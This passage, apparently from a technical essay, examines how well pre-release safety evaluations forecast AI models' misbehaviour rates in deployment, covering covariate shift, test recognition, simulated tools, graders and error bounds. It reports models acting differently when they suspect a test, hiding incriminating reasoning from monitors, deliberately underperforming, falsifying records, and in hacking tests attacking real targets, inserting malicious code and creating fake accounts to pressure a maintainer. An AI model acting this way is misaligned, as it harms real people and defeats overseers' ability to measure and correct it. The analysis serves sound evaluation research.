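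Judging by the harassment figures, the changes were large. In April, OpenAI estimated a rate of 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In July, it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant change from GPT-5.5 in that category, so the new simulation must have given GPT-5.5 a rate far below 56. To check old forecasts, a developer has to keep the old grader and software, or rerun the forecasts with the new versions before looking at the outcomes.

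The newer simulation appears more realistic. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them. OpenAI now also compares one simulation with another, which removes any distortion that affects both models equally. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer unsafe responses about mental health, with no other significant changes. It used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so one of these differences could easily be due to chance.

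For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its employees. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI presents this result, like its earlier coding simulation, as evidence about internal use.

GPT-5.4 therefore seems to be the only release for which OpenAI has published both a blinded forecast and its score against real traffic.

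### How far the results generalise

All of these comparisons with real rates come from one company, which designed the method, ran the tests and holds the data. The four models belong to one series and appeared within about seven months. Assuming no change may work well for such similar models but badly after a bigger jump in abilities. The real rates also cover only the filtered ChatGPT traffic described earlier.

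Using one grader throughout makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all misbehaviour in both the simulation and real traffic, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 would match a measured rate of 20 when the true rate was 40. The study shows how well a simulation predicts what the grader will flag, which matches actual misbehaviour only if the grader is accurate.

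The study also compared only two sources of inputs, which is too few to test whether distance from deployment predicts forecast accuracy. The results for recent traffic and WildChat fit the idea that more similar inputs give better forecasts, as do the two simulations of GPT-5.2, but the researchers didn't measure similarity. No published study appears to have ranked several evaluation sets by their measured distance from deployment and then checked the ranking against real misbehaviour rates.

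A direct test would need perhaps ten evaluation sets, each with its distance from real inputs registered before release, and real misbehaviour rates for several models. OpenAI already has the logs and graders to run it. An outside researcher could too, if a developer published its real rates by category and let them compare the evaluation inputs with real ones without seeing private conversations.

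## When the model behaves differently in the test

An evaluation set can match deployment inputs closely and still give the wrong misbehaviour rate if the model behaves differently in the test. In the GPT-5.4 study, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real product, even though the conversations came from real users. This outcome shift has five main causes: the model recognises the test, simulated tools respond differently from real ones, users react to the new model's answers, the developer changes the system prompt or safeguards, or the grader or its policy changes. Recording more of each input corrects for some of these, but often it only shows that the evaluation set lacks the inputs it needs.

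### Is test recognition outcome shift or missing overlap?

When a model behaves better because it recognises a test, the covariate-shift assumption can still hold. As explained earlier, the relation between input and outcome stays the same if the input record contains the full context, including the cue that reveals the test. If the record omits that cue, the same behaviour looks like a change in the relation and so seems to violate the assumption.

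Suppose a model misbehaves on 20 of every 100,000 contexts that contain a test cue, such as exam-style formatting, and on 100 of every 100,000 that don't. Every context in the evaluation set contains the cue, but only 5% of deployment contexts do. The mix of topics is the same in both. The deployed rate per 100,000 is then

$$0.05 \times 20 + 0.95 \times 100 = 96.$$

If the evaluator records only the topic, the misbehaviour rate for each topic is 20 in the test and 96 in deployment, which is outcome shift. Every topic gets a weight of 1, so the forecast stays at 20. An embedding that discards the cue would have the same problem.

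If the evaluator adds the cue to the record, the outcome relation becomes stable, but 95% of deployment contexts have no counterpart in the test, a problem called missing overlap. Each test item gets a weight of 0.05, so the plain weighted estimate is 1 per 100,000, while the self-normalised estimate is still 20 per 100,000. Weighting fails whether or not the record includes the cue, because the test has no results from contexts without it.

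The evaluator therefore has to add many such contexts. If only 1,000 of 100,000 test items lack the cue, each of them gets a weight of 95. Those 1,000 items should contain about one case of misbehaviour in total, and the effective sample size of the whole test is only about 1,100.

A model can respond only to cues about whether it is being tested, and test cues can appear when the consequences are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet.

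### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

The overlap problem could be severe for traditional tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's reasoning for any statement that it was in an alignment test (one that checks for behaviour such as deception) and for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the output.

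| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Stated awareness of an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (maths competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
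| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The scheming tests check for behaviour such as sabotage. In the reward-hacking tests, the model can score well without doing the task properly. The last four rows are tests of ability.

GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real transcripts and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were casually trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Among roughly 10,000 transcripts from the scheming tests, it classified only about one as real use. An evaluator who added this classification to the input record would therefore have almost no test transcripts resembling deployment to reweight.

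### Why recognition may not change behaviour

These detection rates measure what GPT-5.2 could recognise when asked, not what it considered while doing the task. It classified nearly every AIME transcript as a test, but its reasoning in those transcripts rarely mentioned grading. Recognising a maths exam is also unlikely to change how a model solves the problem.

Williams and colleagues had monitors judge how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests and 50.5 in the scheming tests, but 0.25 in AIME and 0.08 in real traffic. This suggests that alignment tests are the most vulnerable to metagaming. However, the monitors inferred its influence from the model's written reasoning, which can't establish that the model would have acted differently without metagaming.

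Studies of models' internal activations also distinguish recognising a test from behaving differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models (2026)* used a probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell prompts in three benchmarks from WildChat prompts. In all six models, the probe scored a random benchmark prompt higher than a random WildChat prompt more than 70% of the time. But this internal signal did not reliably predict whether a model would mention the test or how much its output would change. Some of what the probe detected may also have been the difference between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, rather than recognition of a test.

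*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability (2026)* tested for a causal effect by shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations towards those for test prompts or deployment prompts, then running the model on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. This changed the rate of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, while random shifts of the same size had no effect. The model became safer when its activations moved towards those for deployment prompts, the opposite of what we would expect if it behaved well only in tests.

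When a model recognises a test, the measured misbehaviour rate can be too low or too high. *EvalDetectBench (2026)* explains that the model may behave well because it knows it is being tested, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

OpenAI found no simple relation between metagaming and misbehaviour in its o3 model either. It compared a version of o3 from late in capabilities training with the released version. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of falsifying records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

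### Rewriting prompts to look like deployment

Rewriting test prompts to look like ordinary requests is one way to add the missing contexts. Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* with 371 role-play prompts, each asking a model to answer as a character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote every prompt seven times in a more conversational style. A probe scored how much each version looked like deployment, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring rewrite, or the original if no rewrite scored higher. They then ran six models on the original and rewritten prompts and had other models classify the answers as honest, deceptive or refusals.

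Deceptive answers fell by an average of 25.5 percentage points after rewriting, while honest answers rose by 12.6 points and refusals by 12.8.

| Model | Change in deceptive answers (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −22.6 | +14.8 |
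| gpt-oss-20b | −2.7 | +1.4 |

The original prompts may make these models look more deceptive than they are in use, but the rewriting may also have changed more than the test cues. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who spreads rumours about a rival for promotion. In the rewritten version, a user asks for advice on subtly damaging a colleague's reputation. A model can treat the role-play as fiction and the request for advice as an attempt to harm someone, so it could refuse the request without having recognised either prompt as a test.

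The rewriting also had a limited effect on realism. The probe classified 14.8% of prompts as deployment-like before rewriting and 26.4% after, so most rewritten prompts still looked like tests. The probe was trained on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, which may be why that model showed the largest change.

A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only a suspected cue, such as exam formatting. If $x$ is the original context and $x'$ is the version without the cue, the effect on that item is $m(x')-m(x)$. The evaluator can average this effect over many items and, if it is large, use the results from the versions without the cue in the forecast. People should also compare the two versions of each item, because a probe can't detect whether the rewriting has changed the user's request.

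### Telling a model that its target is real

Evidence from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, complicates the idea that models misbehave in tests because they think nothing there is real. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

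In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They summarised the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But the additions did not lower its attack rate, and with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

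A model's answer to a question about its situation can therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave there. Most of the other models in the experiment also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. An evaluator can't correct for test recognition by asking the model whether a scenario is real and assuming it will act on its answer.

The experiment doesn't show that recognition never matters. Mythos 5 had already settled on its plan when the replay began, and in its reasoning it often dismissed the maintainer as simulated on poor evidence. The replay was itself a simulation, and the model may have noticed signs of that.

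In a broader test with 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. These newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. They point out that measured rates could be too low if models suspect an alignment test, and too high if models believe they are in a simulation.

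### The GPT-6 Astra replay

Replaying real tasks should remove many test cues, but OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows that some can remain. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks described earlier, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%) for severe misbehaviour. Severe misbehaviour here means actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

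Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so 0.76% is only a rough baseline. Still, the replay seems to have prompted more evaluation awareness in Astra than real work did in its predecessors. Purpose-built tests prompted much more. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest.

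To check whether awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed signs of it. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. A rough calculation also suggests that awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. Even if awareness had prevented every severe flag in the roughly 5,200 tasks where Astra expressed it (9.6% of the total), those tasks would have needed to produce another 39 flags for Astra to match GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. That is more than ten times the rate in Astra's other tasks.

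The check can't rule out awareness that Astra didn't express. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor also uses that reasoning to detect misbehaviour, so it may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's.

Removing the tasks that made either model suspicious also changes the mix of inputs. If models become suspicious mainly when a task offers an unusual temptation, the remaining tasks are safer than the original ones, and the 57% reduction applies only to them, not to all the work employees give the model. A comparison between two models also can't show whether 0.063% is close to Astra's real rate, because the same flaw in the simulation could lower both models' rates.

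### How realistic are simulated tools?

In principle, including every tool response in the input record makes the relation between inputs and outcomes stable again. But if the simulator produces responses that real tools never would, the record only shows that the test lacks real responses, so making the simulator more realistic is the better fix.

Williams and colleagues gave their simulator four resources for coding sessions. The original session lets the simulator repeat an old response when the new model makes the same tool call, and reproduce any service failures. This helps less when the new model takes a very different approach. With a copy of the code, the simulator can run commands that need no network access and return the actual results. A database of past responses shows what each tool usually returns, and read-only network access lets the simulator look up what a request would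 probably have returned.

With all four, the judge picked the simulated session as the real one in 49.5% of pairs, almost the 50% expected from guessing. For Astra, the figure was 42.6%. The judges were different models, GPT-5.4 in the study and GPT-5.6 Sol for Astra, so the lower figure could reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulator. Because the new model wrote the simulated session and an older one wrote the real session, the judge may also have detected differences in how the models work, as well as unrealistic tool responses.

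Even a perfect average score could hide differences that matter for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a login expires in 1 of every 200 real sessions, and the model responds by misusing someone else's password 10% of the time. That is 50 misuses per 100,000 sessions, not far below Astra's total rate of 63 severe flags per 100,000 tasks. If the simulator never produced an expired login, the forecast would miss all of them, but the realism score would fall only from 50% to 49.75%, even if the judge spotted every affected pair.

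A simulator without such help can be much less convincing. In UK AISI's hacking scenarios, a language model invented the tool responses, and in 89% of Astra's runs its reasoning included a statement that they were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of most of their replay results because they couldn't be confident how to interpret its behaviour there.

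### Users who react to the new model

Replayed conversations contain users' reactions to the old model. Suppose 100,000 users ask for insulting text, and both the old and new models refuse at first. After the old model's blunt refusal, 10% of users rephrase the request. The new model refuses more gently, and 30% rephrase. If the new model misbehaves on 2% of rephrased requests, it will misbehave 600 times in deployment. Replaying the old conversations would produce only 200 cases, because they contain 10,000 rephrased requests instead of 30,000.

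If the record contains only the opening request, this is outcome shift, because the same request leads to misbehaviour more often. If every turn is a separate input with its full history, the outcome relation is stable, but the new model has changed the distribution of inputs. Let $x_1$ be the first context, $y$ the model's answer and $u(x_2 \mid x_1,y)$ the probability that the user's reply produces the second context $x_2$. Then

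$$Q_{\text{new}}(x_2)=\sum_{x_1,y} Q(x_1)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x_1)\,u(x_2\mid x_1,y).$$

The old conversations follow the same formula with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in place of $\pi_{\text{new}}$. An evaluator could try to correct them by giving each conversation the weight $\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x_1)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x_1)$, but these weights become extreme as answers get longer. A Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.05 per token between the two models adds up to 25 over a 500-token answer. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the evaluator would then need about $e^{25}$, or 70 billion, conversations.

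A fuller record can therefore reveal the problem, but it doesn't contain the missing conversations. Those have to come from a small trial with real users or from simulated users who respond to the new model. OpenAI uses simulated users to test how its models handle mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm over long conversations, but these users are deliberately adversarial, so the results don't estimate rates in ordinary use. In ChatGPT, the missing conversations may often have little effect, since simulating extra turns did not noticeably improve early forecasts. The effect could be larger for agents that stop to ask for permission. In UK AISI's tests, Astra often asked the user before acting, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, when a real user might have said no.

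### System prompts and safeguards

A fuller record helps most when the system prompt changes, because the evaluator can read the new prompt and rerun the test with it. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace applications with and without a policy, on by default for users, telling the models when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A test without the policy would therefore exaggerate both GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour in use and Astra's advantage over it.

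A single instruction can matter even more. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access.

Weighting can't correct for a prompt that never appears in the test. OpenAI tests for deception without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage deception. This is sensible for studying the model itself, but someone forecasting deception in those products would need results with the instructions included. The evaluator also can't record a prompt that the developer hasn't written yet, so forecasters should specify which version of the prompt they are assuming.

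Safeguards create the same difficulty for forecasts of the whole system's misbehaviour rate. OpenAI tests its models without system-level safeguards and may adjust those safeguards after release. If the evaluator knows which safeguards will apply, they can test the model with those safeguards in place. Otherwise, it's safer to forecast the model's own rate and estimate the safeguards' effect separately.

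### Graders and policies

Changing the grader alters the outcome relation even if the model and its inputs stay the same, because $m$ depends on the grader. Adding more of the input to the record can't fix this, so the evaluator has to keep the outputs and grade the test and deployment results with the same version of the grader. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's results on hard prompts because the graders had changed after its system card came out. OpenAI also increased the number of misalignment categories it tracks in coding sessions from 6 to 11, so overall rates from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

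A fuller record does help when the policy stays the same but sets different limits for different users. OpenAI trains Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with anyone it knows or believes to be under 18, so an answer that is acceptable for an adult may violate the policy for a 15-year-old. If the record leaves out age and the test contains only adult accounts, the same request will appear riskier in deployment than in the test. Adding age to the record explains the difference, but the evaluator still needs test results from accounts the system treats as teenagers'.

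## Checking the assumption and bounding the error

The covariate-shift assumption is that a model will misbehave as often on deployment inputs as it did on similar inputs in testing. Evaluators can't check this from ungraded deployment inputs. Before release, they can check it only on earlier models or between evaluation sets, and a direct check on the new model has to wait until people use it. The forecast should therefore include a range that allows for the assumption being wrong.

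### What ungraded data can't determine

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general limit on forecasts of this kind. Knowing the full distribution of the labelled data and the exact distribution of the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on them. That also requires assumptions about the shift that fix the relation between input and outcome for the new inputs. Collecting more data of either kind can't replace these assumptions.

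If the labelled data cover the new inputs, covariate shift meets this condition by assuming that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Label shift meets it too, but Garg and colleagues give an example in which the two assumptions imply different error rates from the same data, so no method can be right under both.

The same problem arises for misbehaviour rates. Suppose the evaluator sorts requests into routine and sensitive ones, and the new model could behave in one of two ways in deployment. Rates are per 100,000 requests.

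| | Evaluation set | Deployment in world A | Deployment in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sensitive requests | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Misbehaviour on routine requests | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Misbehaviour on sensitive requests | 400 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Overall rate | 205 | 29.5 | 209.5 |

In world B, the model recognises when a sensitive request is a test, and misbehaves a tenth as often on these as on real sensitive requests. Before release, the evaluator has the same test inputs, graded outputs and reference inputs in both worlds, so weighting gives a forecast of 29.5 in each. That forecast is exactly right in world A but seven times too low in world B, where the unweighted forecast of 205 would have been almost exactly right.

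*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves a similar result about training classifiers. Some pairs of tasks look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the classifier on one and makes it much worse on the other. The paper also calls the covariate-shift assumption "rather weak", because learning can still fail if the two input distributions differ too much or if no available classifier does well on both. For a forecaster, the first problem includes the missing overlap described earlier.

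In Leest and colleagues' music-subscription experiment, weighting worked well when customers really became less active and badly when a fault recorded active customers as inactive. The researchers also tried optimal transport, which matches each new customer to an old one and uses the old customer's outcome, so it suits a change in how data are recorded. Its error in the estimated F1 score was 0.05 under the fault but 0.41 when behaviour changed. When both happened at once, assuming no change gave an error of 0.06, compared with 0.11 for weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport.

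A weaker assumption than covariate shift is sometimes enough. Chen and colleagues allow the outcome and a few features to shift together. They prove that unlabelled data then determine the new distribution if the other features differ enough between outcomes. This condition can fail if more than half of the features may shift.

### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Some methods appear to avoid the problem by looking at how a model responds to the new inputs. Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence is a simple example. Suppose an image classifier is wrong on 10% of labelled images, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of them. The method takes 0.7 as its threshold, so if confidence is below 0.7 on 18% of the new images, it predicts an error rate of 18%.

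On a range of image and text datasets, Garg and colleagues' method estimated error two to four times more accurately than earlier methods. But it assumes that the confidence threshold set on the labelled data also works on the new data. If the classifier becomes confidently wrong, the predicted error stays low while the real error rises. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like all others, must fail under some shifts.

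Agreement on the line uses several models instead. Miller and colleagues found a straight-line relation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data. For many sets of neural networks, the rates at which two networks give the same answer on familiar and new data follow nearly the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a forecaster can estimate the line from agreement and use it to convert each network's known accuracy on familiar data into a prediction for the new data. This assumes that the two lines match, which fails if the networks all learn the same misleading cue, because they then agree on wrong answers.

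Neither method is easy to apply to open-ended outputs. Average thresholded confidence would need a separate risk score, perhaps from an automatic judge that takes little compute, in place of the chat model's confidence in its words. The evaluator would also have to run the new model on the reference inputs, and it may then be better to grade the outputs properly. If only 3 of 10,000 test outputs show misbehaviour, the threshold depends on the three or four highest scores.

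Agreement has a similar problem with rare outcomes. Two chat models almost never write the same text, so the evaluator has to compare something simpler, such as whether both refuse. Even if every output were graded perfectly, agreement would provide little information. If two models each misbehave on 30 of every 100,000 inputs, they agree 99.94% of the time if their failures never coincide and 100% of the time if they always do, the same as two models that never misbehave.

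### Back-testing on earlier models

A more useful check, mentioned earlier, is to compare the previous model's weighted rate on the candidate set with its known deployed rate.

A match between the forecast and the deployed rate is weaker evidence than it seems. In the three-set example, the previous model's deployed rate was 56 per 100,000, and set 2's weighted forecast for it had a standard error of 18. Even if the forecast was exactly 56, sampling error could hide a bias of nearly a factor of two in either direction.

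The bias may also change from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues' figures make it possible to calculate how many times higher the unsafe share on OpenAI's hard prompts was than the deployed rate for each model:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 1,030 | 420 | 120 | 150 |
| Harassment | 750 | 420 | 340 | 330 |
| Violence | 1,180 | 1,280 | 800 | 1,230 |
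| Violent wrongdoing | 50 | 210 | 80 | 180 |

A back-test on GPT-5 would have suggested dividing the hard-prompt result for violent wrongdoing by about 50, but the right divisor for GPT-5.1 was about 210. These results are unweighted, so some of the change may come from models improving at different rates on hard and ordinary requests. Weighting could correct for that, but not for a change in how the model behaves when tested.

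The evaluator can test the whole forecasting procedure, including the choice of evaluation set and weights, by holding out one past release at a time. They forecast the release's deployed rate using only information from before it, then compare the forecast with the real rate. For example, a simple procedure multiplies the previous model's deployed rate by the ratio of the new model's hard-prompt score to the previous model's. For GPT-5.4's harassment rate, this gives $56.0 \times 21.0/19.0 \approx 62$ per 100,000, close to the real 63.4.

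The success with harassment in GPT-5.4 is unusual, and an evaluator who had looked only at that case would have trusted the procedure far too much. Williams and colleagues' figures allow 24 such forecasts across three releases, leaving out extremism, where every hard-prompt score was zero. The median multiplicative error is about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for assuming no change from the previous model, and the procedure is more accurate than that assumption in only 8 of the 24 cases.

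Back-tests reveal persistent problems, such as a simulator that never produces tool failures. They can miss anything that first appears with the new model, such as a better ability to recognise tests or access to a tool that no earlier model had. Holding out past releases has the same weakness, and four models from one series provide only three such tests.

### Comparing evaluation sets within a category

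An evaluator can also check for outcome shift in the new model itself by comparing its misbehaviour rates on the same kind of request across sets, as in the earlier discussion of pooling.

This check works best for categories with high misbehaviour rates, because it needs many cases of misbehaviour. If the two sets are the same size, an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in a category's rate requires about 25 cases in one set and 50 in the other. That takes about 2,500 inputs from each set if the lower rate is 1,000 per 100,000, and about 250,000 if it is 10 per 100,000.

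Two sets can also agree because they share a flaw. If both use the same unrealistic simulator, or the model recognises both as tests, their results may match but still differ from deployment. At least one set should therefore consist of conversations that the model rarely takes for a test.

### Splitting a gap into its causes

When graded results exist on both sides, an evaluator can estimate how much of a gap comes from inputs and how much from outcome shift. Cai and colleagues do this by comparing the two outcome relations on a shared distribution $S$, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both collections:

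$$S(x) \propto \frac{P_k(x)\,Q(x)}{P_k(x)+Q(x)}.$$

The gap then splits into three parts:

$$r_Q-r_k = \underbrace{\mathbb E_S[m_k]-\mathbb E_{P_k}[m_k]}_{\text{more of the risky inputs tested}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_S[m_Q-m_k]}_{\text{outcome shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[m_Q]-\mathbb E_S[m_Q]}_{\text{inputs rare or absent in the test}}.$$

Suppose a test is 60% routine chat and 40% tool use, while deployment is 30% routine chat, 40% tool use and 30% file uploads. The shared distribution is half routine chat and half tool use. In the test, the model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 in chat and 100 in tool use. In deployment, the rates are 10 in chat, 200 in tool use and 300 with file uploads. The overall rate is 46 in the test and 173 in deployment. Of the gap of 127, 9 comes from the shift from the test mix to the shared distribution, 50 from the higher misbehaviour rate in deployment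 on the shared distribution, and 68 from the shift from the shared distribution to the deployment mix.

Each part needs a different response. Reweighting can correct the 9. For the 50, the evaluator has to find what makes tool use riskier in deployment, perhaps a missing feature or unrealistic tool responses. The 68 comes mostly from file uploads, which the next test should include. Cai and colleagues warn that the line between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary.

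Their experiments on predicting employment show why the split is useful. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to people rarely seen in training. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, the method attributed more of the drop to inputs that the data did contain, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

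The method needs graded results from deployment, so an evaluator can use it for the previous model but not for an unreleased one. The previous model's results would show which kind of error to expect again, though the new model may have different problems. The method also counts the effect of any unrecorded change in the inputs as outcome shift, so its result depends on what was recorded.

### How large is outcome shift in other fields?

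Research in other fields suggests that outcome shift is common when the recorded features are incomplete. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes it as common in tabular data because of missing variables and hidden confounders. In computer vision, input changes are more common, since people label different images consistently. A short record of topic and length resembles tabular data because it also leaves out relevant variables.

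If outcome shift were usually no larger than the shift in inputs, an evaluator could use the inputs to estimate how wrong a forecast might be. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) found evidence for such a relation in two projects that repeated psychology experiments at many sites. They analysed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses across 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one site from the results at the other and participants' characteristics, such as age and education.

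After adjusting for these characteristics, the real results still fell outside the prediction intervals too often. But Jin and colleagues found that, on a standard scale, outcome shift was often smaller than the shift in characteristics. When they used the shift in characteristics as an upper limit on outcome shift, the intervals contained the real results as often as intended. Intervals based on the worst possible outcome shift did too, but they were much wider.

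Applying this relation to safety tests would be risky. Jin and colleagues limit it to settings like theirs, where researchers try to keep conditions the same but many small, accidental differences remain. Two samples of ordinary traffic from neighbouring months might fit that description, but prompts that someone selected because earlier models failed on them don't, and neither does a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

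### Grading an early sample after launch

Once the new model is in use, grading a random sample of its outputs tests the forecast directly, but a small sample again contains too few cases. Suppose the forecast is 20 per 100,000 turns and the real rate is 40. A sample of 10,000 turns would contain, on average, two cases if the forecast were right and four at the real rate. An alarm triggered by five or more cases would give a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect the doubling only 37% of the time. With 100,000 turns and an alarm at 28 or more cases, the false-alarm rate is similar, but the chance of detecting the doubling is about 98%.

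Williams and colleagues made a similar calculation for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had anticipated. They assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then be 95% confident of finding every new kind with a rate of at least 2.86 per 100,000.

Ungraded outputs can sometimes make a small graded sample more informative. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 to 100 labelled examples with 1,000 unlabelled ones from the same distribution, and infers the missing labels from the scores that several classifiers give each example. This reduced the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labelled examples alone. Automatic judges could supply such scores for a chat model's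 outputs. But if the model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 outputs, a sample of 1,100 would usually contain no misbehaviour for the method to learn from.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how slowly monitoring can detect outcome shift even when errors are far more common. The researchers studied classifiers that identify what a user wants and act only when they seem reliable. To simulate outcome shift, they turned some confident, correct results into errors without changing the inputs. Importance weights couldn't help because the ratio of the two input distributions was 1 everywhere. The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and checked for problems at 40 points.

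Priye and colleagues report that within 2,000 probes the monitor detected "only 11.3% of a 2.5% conditional shift". The 2.5% is the size of the shift, but they don't define the 11.3%. It is probably the share of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm, since they ran five models 30 times each, and 17 alarms in 150 runs would be 11.3%. An increase in misbehaviour from 20 to 40 per 100,000 would be a much smaller shift, affecting only 0.02% of outputs.

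An early sample also misses attacks that users discover later and the effects of later changes to the system prompt. By the time the evaluator has graded enough outputs, the model has already reached many users.

### A bound on the effect of outcome shift

Since no check can rule out outcome shift before release, the evaluator can calculate how much a given amount of it would matter. Let $G \ge 1$ be the largest factor by which the probability of misbehaviour on any input might differ between test and deployment:

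$$\frac{m_k(x)}{G} \le m_Q(x) \le G\,m_k(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

Multiplying by $Q(x)$ and adding up over all inputs gives

$$\frac{r_w}{G} \le r_Q \le G\,r_w, \qquad r_w=\sum_x Q(x)\,m_k(x),$$

where $r_w$ is the weighted rate. So if the weighted rate is 30 per 100,000 and $G=2$, the deployed rate lies between 15 and 60. If the evaluator weights on a short record, the limit applies to the average risk given that record.

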